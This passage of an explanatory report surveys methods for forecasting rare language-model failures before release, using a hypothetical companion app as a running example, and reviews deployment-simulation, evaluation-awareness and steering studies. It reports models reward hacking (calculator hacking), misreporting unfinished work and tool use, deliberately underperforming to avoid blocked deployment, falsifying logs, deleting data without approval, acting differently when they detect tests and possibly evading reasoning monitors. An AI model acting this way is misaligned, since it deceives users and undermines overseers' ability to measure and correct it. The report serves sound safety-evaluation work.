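Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a pool of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, measure how badly results on the first predict results on the second, and train the model to reduce that error. A safeguard blocks changes that would make the model riskier on any input. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. For one small model on the toxic messages, the squared error typically fell by a factor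 of 3.3, which means the error itself fell by a little under half.

This would let a developer keep using a small test set, but it would require extra training. The developer would also have to define the failure before training, and making the password forecast accurate gives no assurance about any other failure. A company like Parlour, which rents its model, may not be able to retrain it.

### Making failures common on purpose

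Other researchers try to reduce the number of answers needed for each query. The main technique is importance sampling, in which the tester collects answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a bad reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the real model and 1 in 100 under the altered one. Each time the altered model writes it, the tester counts only a thousandth of a failure. If ten of 1,000 answers are this reply, the estimate is 10 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, the correct figure. The real model would probably not have produced the reply at all in 1,000 answers.

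In general, if p(x) is the real model's probability of writing reply x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Angell and colleagues altered the model by steering its activations, for instance away from refusal. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, Parlour could cover 1,000 queries with half a million answers. The technique also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, which are more relevant to a companion product than bomb-making. However, those tests used only 20 leading questions for each trait, on two small models, with one reply per conversation.

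The approach assumes that the altered model fails in the same ways as the real one. If the real model can fail in a way that the altered model almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the mistake. The tester also needs access to the network's weights and a good grader.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a different technique from physics to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. The software cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. After many rounds the stories become extremely difficult, and a final calculation corrects for this bias to recover the original probabilities. According to the paper's plain-language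 summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study some texts that should occur once in a hundred trillion.

That is an enormous saving, and the basic version needs only the model's outputs, so an outside researcher could use it without access to the model's weights. But the method requires a score that rises gradually as the text gets closer to failure. Readability has such a score, but "encouraged the user to stop taking medicine" is closer to a yes-or-no matter, so someone would have to invent a scale for it. The main experiment covered just one prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. Dorman and colleagues expect their estimates for the rarest texts to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

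Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They point out that nobody had independently checked the estimates for the rarest failures. When they tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They also object that Angell and colleagues need examples of a failure to build their altered model, and such examples are hard to get when the failure is rare.

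Their own method trains the altered model directly by rewarding it for getting closer to the failure, so training can start without any examples of the failure. They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, where particular pieces of text appear, it was over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million. However, the models were small, and every estimate is for a fixed prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the extra training. It samples only from the original model and keeps shifting effort towards unfinished replies that seem likelier to end in failure.

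### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also use a second model that fails more often, but they blend the two models' outputs instead of reweighting individual replies. Their example is Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. At each step of a reply, both models give every possible next piece of text a raw score, called a logit, which the software then converts into a probability. They blend the two sets of logits in a chosen proportion, α, where 0 is the unsafe model and 1 is the original.

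They measure how often the blended models comply with a harmful request, using only blends that comply less than half the time. In this range, they find that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They extend the line to α = 1, which is the original model. If a blend with α = 0.6 complied 10% of the time and one with α = 0.8 complied 1% of the time, the forecast for the original model would be 0.1%.

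They tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, and others produced none. The method told the two groups apart as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers. This is useful, but it only measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, and the ranking can be good even if every estimated rate is ten times too low. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling tested drew answers straight from the unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the altered model close to the original.

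The method needs a suitable less safe model, and no theory guarantees that the line will stay straight. In principle, it has a large advantage for companion products because any pass-or-fail check can define the failure, including a check on a whole conversation. Parlour could measure how often blended models fail over fifty turns and extrapolate from that. Pernice and Aranguri suggest this use but haven't tested it.

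### Failures and queries outside the sample

Each of these methods requires someone to define the failure first. Jones and colleagues need a rule that labels an answer as good or bad, Angell and colleagues need a grader, and Dorman and colleagues need a score. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so a better estimate of rare failures would not have helped. Researchers who try to estimate rare outputs from a model's internal computations also need a definition. For companion products, that definition may be hard to write, because when the harm is a user's gradual isolation, there may be no single bad reply to count.

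The methods also depend on which queries the tester samples. Importance sampling and its relatives estimate the risk of a given query, so the tester has to choose the right one first. Extreme-value forecasts cover unseen queries, but only those from the same source as the test set. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the source changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for it. Replaying past conversations gives a more realistic source, but the number of conversations replayed still limits how rare a failure the tester can detect.

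At Parlour, a character that becomes popular next month may lead to a kind of conversation that today's tests don't include, however many the company runs.

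## Can replaying old conversations forecast a new model's faults?

A company with an existing chatbot can test an unreleased model on its users' stored conversations instead of inventing realistic queries. It has the model write the next reply in each conversation and counts the faults. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

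### The five steps

Parlour could use the method when it switches to a newer model.

1. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each of these openings, under conditions as close as possible to those in the live app.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of fault that are not yet on the company's list.
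4. The company adds any new faults to the list, fixes the grader's instructions for each one, and counts. If the grader flags 12 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After release, the company runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Because real users wrote the openings, they contain few hints of a test. (GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, and 5.4% of real ones.)

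The last step makes the forecast checkable, but the same grader produces both counts being compared. If the grader misses half of all bad replies before release, it will probably miss half afterwards too. The forecast can then look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate.

### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Graders looked for 20 faults in the last reply of each conversation. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing facts and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

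The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind test. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes couldn't have influenced the new forecasts, but the model had already been in use for weeks. A company deciding whether to release it would have had only the March set.

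Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two forecasts that take less work. One used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. This set covers nine of the disallowed-content faults. The other used each fault's rate in the previous model as the prediction for the new one.

### How good the forecasts were

These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

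| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay did best at forecasting the direction of large changes. Across the three newer releases, the rate of a disallowed-content fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts test set did so in 7. Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no bad replies from any model and so predicted no change. The replay was right on all four of the large changes in GPT-5.4, compared with two for the test set. For the 14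 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the test set 9 times, which is about as good as guessing.

The forecast rates were usually close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some faults are about a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that copies the rates from GPT-5.2.

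The formal comparison with last time's rates was also disappointing. If a grader flags a fault K times in N replies, a forecast rate of p receives the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test of whether it was better). Common faults affect this average most. The replay's better score on lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

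Williams and colleagues point out that the replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those faults guarantees that a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which faults will change that much. For the other 9 faults, which changed less, the forecast of no change was better 6 times.

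The replay beat Challenging Prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers found and corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory. The forecasts made before the release had no statistically significant advantage over either baseline.

The method is therefore most useful as a warning. If a replay shows a fault becoming several times more common, the developer should investigate before release, but a forecast of little change is less reliable.

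### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model does a calculation in the browser and presents it as a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. A user might trust such an answer too much, because the model has not consulted any source. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what the developer wanted.

Replaying old conversations could have revealed calculator hacking before anyone had named it. When Williams and colleagues retrospectively simulated the GPT-5.1 release, their automated audit found the fault, even though it was new to that model. Ordinary conversation openings were enough to provoke it. This kind of audit doesn't need a list of faults in advance, so it might also have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy.

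Finding one fairly common fault is still weak evidence that the audit would find others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. A fault with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, and almost certainly at least ten times. They therefore concluded that no new fault was that common, which assumes that the audit detects any fault that appears at least ten times.

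The replay's worst rate forecast was also for calculator hacking. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. Instead, the rate roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Splitting the error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected the openings. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

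forecast / actual = (forecast / new replay) × (new replay / actual)

Any difference between the forecast and the new replay comes from the conversations, since both use the same model and environment. The actual rate is measured on the same conversations as the new replay, so the environment accounts for any difference between those two.

Suppose the forecast for a fault at Parlour is 10 per 100,000, the new replay gives 20, and the actual rate is 40. Then changed conversations and an unfaithful environment each halved the forecast. If the actual rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel, and the forecast would match it by luck.

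For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem, which they say they have since fixed, was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. That is fairly encouraging, because engineers can make a replay more faithful but can't control how users' behavior changes from month to month.

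Changes in how people use a model still matter. The typical fault varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, though OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The study drew its conversation openings from a long period, and the researchers now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

Tools make a faithful replay harder. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and websites, and letting an untested model run them could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the second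 model access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections.

### Later releases

OpenAI kept using the method but did not properly check its next set of ChatGPT forecasts, which were for GPT-5.5. In its GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the actual rates. It promised to make such checks a priority. Until it publishes one, the main blind test of the method on ordinary chat is still the one for GPT-5.4.

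The same card reports that a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT produced no calculator hacking. The earlier replay badly underestimated this fault, so the new result needs confirmation from real use. The card also gives a median environment error of a factor of 1.5 for the new simulation, and some individual errors were too large to be chance.

Replaying internal coding work has a better record, though a short one. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its own employees used the model. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for such actions in 54,218 replayed tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

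### What outsiders can do with public data

Outside researchers can't get OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write a new last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the fault rates in those replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

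Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish a rare fault from a common one, but often not to tell whether a new model is slightly better than the last.

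OpenAI's graders can normally read a model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. When the graders couldn't read it, the average error for the misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. Replaying WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. Errors were much larger for the six faults most closely tied to tools and long tasks, because WildChat contains little of either. In a sample of 100,000 replies, one flagged reply gives an estimated rate of 1 per 100,000. If none are flagged, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, by the rule of three.

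They then used 10,000 WildChat messages to compare 15 models from four companies. Private logs don't allow this comparison because competitors don't share them. But nobody outside those companies can check the rates against real use, and the judge was itself an OpenAI model.

WildChat is a poor substitute for companion conversations. About 67% of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that people who volunteered to share their chats left out more sensitive uses. An outside auditor of Parlour would need long, personal conversations, which few users would agree to publish.

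### Replaying a companion product

When Parlour changes models, it has an advantage over an outsider because it has its own logs. It could replay last week's conversations with each user's character and stored memories as they were at the time. If a user has since changed a character from a strict teacher to a girlfriend, replaying an old message with the new description would test a conversation that never took place.

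Such a replay suits faults that appear within a single reply, such as encouraging someone to stop taking medicine. Rare faults still need a targeted sample, even more than they do in tests of whole conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a faulty reply, each conversation has twenty replies, and the replay regenerates only one of them at random, a million replays would produce an average of 0.5 faulty replies.

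A company launching its first companion has no logs to replay, and the developer of the underlying model may not be able to help. Williams and colleagues excluded all traffic from OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models, so their results don't cover apps like Parlour, even if those apps use the same models. A new company could run a small trial and replay its conversations, but early volunteers may differ from later customers.

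The study also excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with Temporary Chats (a more private mode) and conversations with attached files. People may well choose private settings for the conversations that matter most to a companion test, although the study has no data on this. If 10% of Parlour's conversations were excluded, and a fault were ten times as common in them as in the rest, the true rate would be 1.9 times the forecast. The check after release would not reveal this if it excluded the same conversations.

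Next month's users may also behave differently. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For a companion, that could be a new voice or a longer memory. Parlour could forecast a separate rate for each kind of conversation, such as romance, grief or fantasy adventure, and recalculate the total for different mixes. This would help if an existing kind became more common, but Parlour would still have no rate for a kind that no user has yet had.

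### One reply at a time

The replay regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user and a persona change each other. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user's latest message responds to that model. A new model tested on the fiftieth message of a conversation is therefore continuing a relationship that the user formed with the old model.

This can hide a large change. For example, suppose 1% of messages to Parlour's old model come from users who already depend on it heavily. Both the old and new models deepen the dependence in 1% of their replies to these messages, and never in other replies. A replay therefore gives both models a rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the new model is warmer, heavily dependent users might send 3% of its messages after a few weeks. Its real rate would then be 3 in 10,000, even though the two models were equally faulty on every opening in the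 test.

Williams and colleagues considered this limitation and report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no details. The result may well be right for ChatGPT, where many of the faults they studied, such as inventing a tool's output, happen within one reply. But their graders labelled only the last reply, so harm that built up over several replies might not have counted. A replay environment can also distort a rate by a factor of 20, which could easily hide a modest improvement from simulating more turns.

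With a companion, however, the user may return every day for months, the memory carries each conversation into the next, and the fault may be a gradual change in the user. A few extra simulated turns might not capture that change either, because the model playing the user would need to grow attached, or withdraw from friends, the way a person does.

The GPT-5.4 results give some reason for concern. Emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation, is the tracked fault closest to a companion's main risk. The replay forecast a slight fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 32.1. At these rates and twenty replies per conversation, Parlour would have expected about 2,100 such replies a day and got about 6,400. Feedback between users and the model could have caused some of the error, but so could differences between the replay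 environment and real use.

OpenAI also tests emotional reliance in long conversations with a simulated user who responds to what the model writes. Its GPT-5.6 system card explains that some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. These tests don't forecast rates, because OpenAI makes them difficult on purpose. In the emotional reliance test, 95.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and 98.5% of GPT-5.4's complied with OpenAI's policy. The newer model looked safer in this test too, although its rate in real use was about two and a half times as high. The test and the rate in real use cover different conversations, so both can be accurate, but a developer who relied on either the replay or the simulated users would have wrongly expected the rate to fall.

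Another way to look for harm that builds up is to look for changes in the user. OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for points where a user's mood worsens, then asks them whether something the model did might have caused it. This could reveal a fault nobody has defined, and a companion company could look for similar changes over weeks. But the method requires the user's next message, and a replay ends before the user can respond to the new model.

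## What happens when a model can tell it is being tested?

Test conversations are usually written to provoke a particular fault, and few come from real users. Current models can often tell that they are being tested. The term for this, evaluation awareness, covers three things. A model may classify a conversation as a test when someone asks it to. It may raise the subject unprompted in the reasoning it writes before answering, which researchers call verbalized awareness. Or it may act differently because it has recognised the test.

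Only a change in behaviour makes the test result wrong. Suppose a model treats a share t of test conversations as tests, and a share u of real ones. Let r₁ be its failure rate when it treats a conversation as a test, and r₀ its failure rate otherwise. If the conversations are alike in other respects, then

test result − real rate = (t − u)(r₁ − r₀)

If Parlour's model behaves the same whether or not it takes a conversation for a test, r₁ equals r₀ and the test is accurate, even if the model recognises every script. But suppose it mishandles 0.5% of the crisis conversations it takes for tests and 2% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 80% of the test scripts and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the company will measure a failure rate of 0.8%, but the rate in real crisis conversations will be 1.9%.

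### How often models recognise a test

In their replay study, Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. To measure recognition, they gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from ordinary use or an evaluation. Other graders read the model's original reasoning, one looking for statements that the model was in an alignment test and another for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

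| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Spoken awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

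Two further sets of tests, both private to OpenAI, gave recognition rates of 98.9% and 99.5%. The model recognised almost every traditional test when asked, but rarely mentioned this unprompted. Even the 26.8% comes mostly from one of the 15 scheming tests, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. The rate was about 2% across the other 14 tests, and zero in eight of them.

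The classifier's reasoning mostly cited crude cues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, found that the models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the setting was. If that holds more widely, testers gain little by inventing a convincing company and emails when the request is one that nobody would make.

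These recognition rates are probably higher than the share of tests that GPT-5.2 treats as tests while answering, because the classifier saw the whole conversation, including the reply, and the question itself raised the possibility of a test. Still, the rates for tests and real use differ by about 94 percentage points, so test results could be heavily biased if recognition changes behaviour.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

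Evidence suggests that models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and not always for the better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, by Abdelnabi and Salem, reports that models that detect a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake.

How a model interprets a test seems to affect its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In some cases the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in others that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark. A single "awareness rate" would count both kinds together, though they predict opposite errors in a safety test.

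In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied where this reasoning comes from. They examined versions of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. During this reinforcement learning, spoken awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

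The model didn't behave better as it reasoned more about oversight. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high. One reason may be that a model can recognise a test and still misjudge which behaviour the test rewards, for example by concluding that it should follow a dangerous instruction when the right answer is to refuse.

Later training, including alignment training, had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment and may deliberately do badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the falls in the log test might mean the model learned to behave well for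 good reasons, or merely that it learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. They had not yet found a way to tell which.

### Suppressing the recognition

In a more direct experiment, developers use steering to weaken a model's internal representation of being tested, then run the test again. If the model fails more often, the original result may have been too favourable.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the experiment, which comes from the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests). The rate at which the model said it was being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and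 9%, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The original score of 0% was therefore poor evidence that the model would never misbehave in the same situations.

The effect in Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, was smaller. Anthropic found "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Longterm Wiki reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't properly assess the model's alignment because its awareness of being tested was so strong.

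Anthropic offered two interpretations of its result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users and the original result would stand. thezvi comments that it should not be so difficult to test which is right. He also notes that the steering reduced spoken awareness but had much less effect on unspoken awareness. If so, the experiment could have understated the problem, because much of the awareness remained.

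The intervention might also change something other than awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) checked this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons (single numbers within the network's layers) whose values differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. Then, while the model wrote new answers, they held those neurons at their usual values for the other sentences. When they did this with 5,000 neurons, the model nearly stopped mentioning that it was being tested, but it also refused fewer harmful requests.

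The missing remarks about being tested were not the main cause of the drop in refusals. On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues ran a third version to measure how much of the fall had nothing to do with awareness. It held the same neurons but preserved their direct push along the refusal direction, the direction in the model's activations that leads it to refuse. In an invented example, if the model refuses 60% of requests normally, 50% with the full intervention and 55% with the version that preserves the push, then 5 of the 10 points come from weakening refusal directly. In the actual experiment, this direct effect made up 48–57% of the fall. The missing remarks explained 4–10%,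 a share small enough to be chance. Unspoken awareness could account for at most the remaining 39–47%, which may also include the effects of other internal changes.

In this model, a tester who blamed the whole fall on awareness would overstate its effect by about a factor of two. The shares can't be carried over to Claude, because Anthropic used a different method and measured more than refusals. But they do show that a rise in bad behaviour after suppression doesn't prove the model had been behaving well because of the test. A lighter intervention may be more informative. When the researchers held only 1,000 neurons, spoken awareness fell significantly while refusals stayed close to normal.

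The result may also explain why other studies seem to disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a reasoning model's remark that it was being tested had little effect on what it did. A study by the research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which Bharadwaj summarises, concluded that models' stated awareness of being tested inflates their safety scores. Both could be right if the remark itself does little but tends to appear when the model is already inclined to refuse.

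Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 describes "only modest behavioral effects" from evaluation awareness and from reasoning about grading, though Anthropic considers both trends worth watching. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* explains that the company checked this against evidence from internal pilot use and from test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real ones. That seems the better kind of evidence because it doesn't require altering the model, but it depends on Anthropic being right about what the model could distinguish.

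### How far to trust written reasoning

If a model writes that it is probably being tested, a tester has good reason to believe that it has recognised the test, but a model's silence is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with what a probe found in their activations. In every model, the probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary chat better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers would (the correlation stayed below 0.19). The probe may explain part of this mismatch, because it could be reacting to the style of benchmark questions rather than to anything like a belief about being tested.

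Outsiders often see even less, because companies may publish only a summary of the reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts with their summaries, and a grader found clear awareness of being tested in 5.1% of the full texts and 2.6% of the summaries. Even the full text can be hard to interpret. The o3 versions that OpenAI studied came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading them, and researchers noticed this only after extensive manual reading.

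OpenAI's newest evidence is less reassuring. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, according to Gizmodo. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. It says these findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It also says Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

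The findings mostly concern what Astra can do when told to, rather than what it does unprompted. But Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the replay study, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports. Some outside experts worry more about Astra's successors. They fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design, called looped Transformers, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all, Fortune (2026) reports.

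Less readable reasoning would also affect the fault counts in a replay. For example, OpenAI's grader for "fabricated facts" looks for replies that present something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a new model stopped writing down such doubts, the measured rate would fall even if the model invented just as many facts.

### Crisis scripts and everyday flattery

Tests of how a companion product handles emergencies are probably the most likely to look artificial. In a typical script, a new user might announce a plan for suicide within a few messages, in tidy prose, whereas a real user might mention it in passing after three months of talk about work and an ex-boyfriend. A model that recognises the script may give a textbook answer that the real user wouldn't get.

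Before relying on its scripts, Parlour could mix them with real crisis conversations from its logs, with strict privacy protection, and ask the model to sort the scripts from the real conversations. If the model does no better than chance, its ability to recognize a test is unlikely to bias the results much. If it sorts them almost perfectly, the scripts can still reveal faults, but a low failure rate on them is only weak evidence of a low rate among users.

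Such tests do reveal faults. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse. The company largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai. Parlour writes its own prompt, so it wouldn't automatically get that fix.

Role-play adds the opposite risk, that a model may mistake a real person's distress for a test or part of the story. A companion's character has an invented life, so even a real conversation is partly fiction. Abdelnabi and Salem found that some models can be less careful when the stakes seem unreal. If a companion model behaves this way, the user in distress gets a worse answer. Suppressing the model's sense that something is fictional might not be a good remedy, since the persona may depend on it.

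Many companion faults can escape notice even when the model doesn't recognise a test. GPT-4o's flattery did, since there was no test for it. Recognition probably doesn't explain why the replay underestimated emotional reliance in GPT-5.4 threefold either. The conversation openings came from real users, and replies that expressed awareness of being tested were almost as rare in the replay (2.7 per 100,000) as in real use (2.2 per 100,000).

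## What can looking inside a model establish before release?

Activations give testers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's replies or its written reasoning, both of which can mislead. But activations exist only for text the network has processed, so if none of Parlour's test conversations mentions medication, testers can't see what happens inside the model when a user asks about it.

The rule of three applies here too. If a perfect internal detector for the medication fault raised no alarm in 10,000 ordinary conversations, the upper bound on the fault's rate would be the same as if a perfect grader had found no faults in the replies.

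Internal evidence is more useful when the warning sign is more common than the fault. Suppose the model comes close to giving the bad advice in one conversation in 1,000, but actually gives it in only one in 100,000. A tester who can recognise the near misses in the activations needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one, while a tester who can only read replies needs about 300,000 for the same chance of seeing the bad advice.

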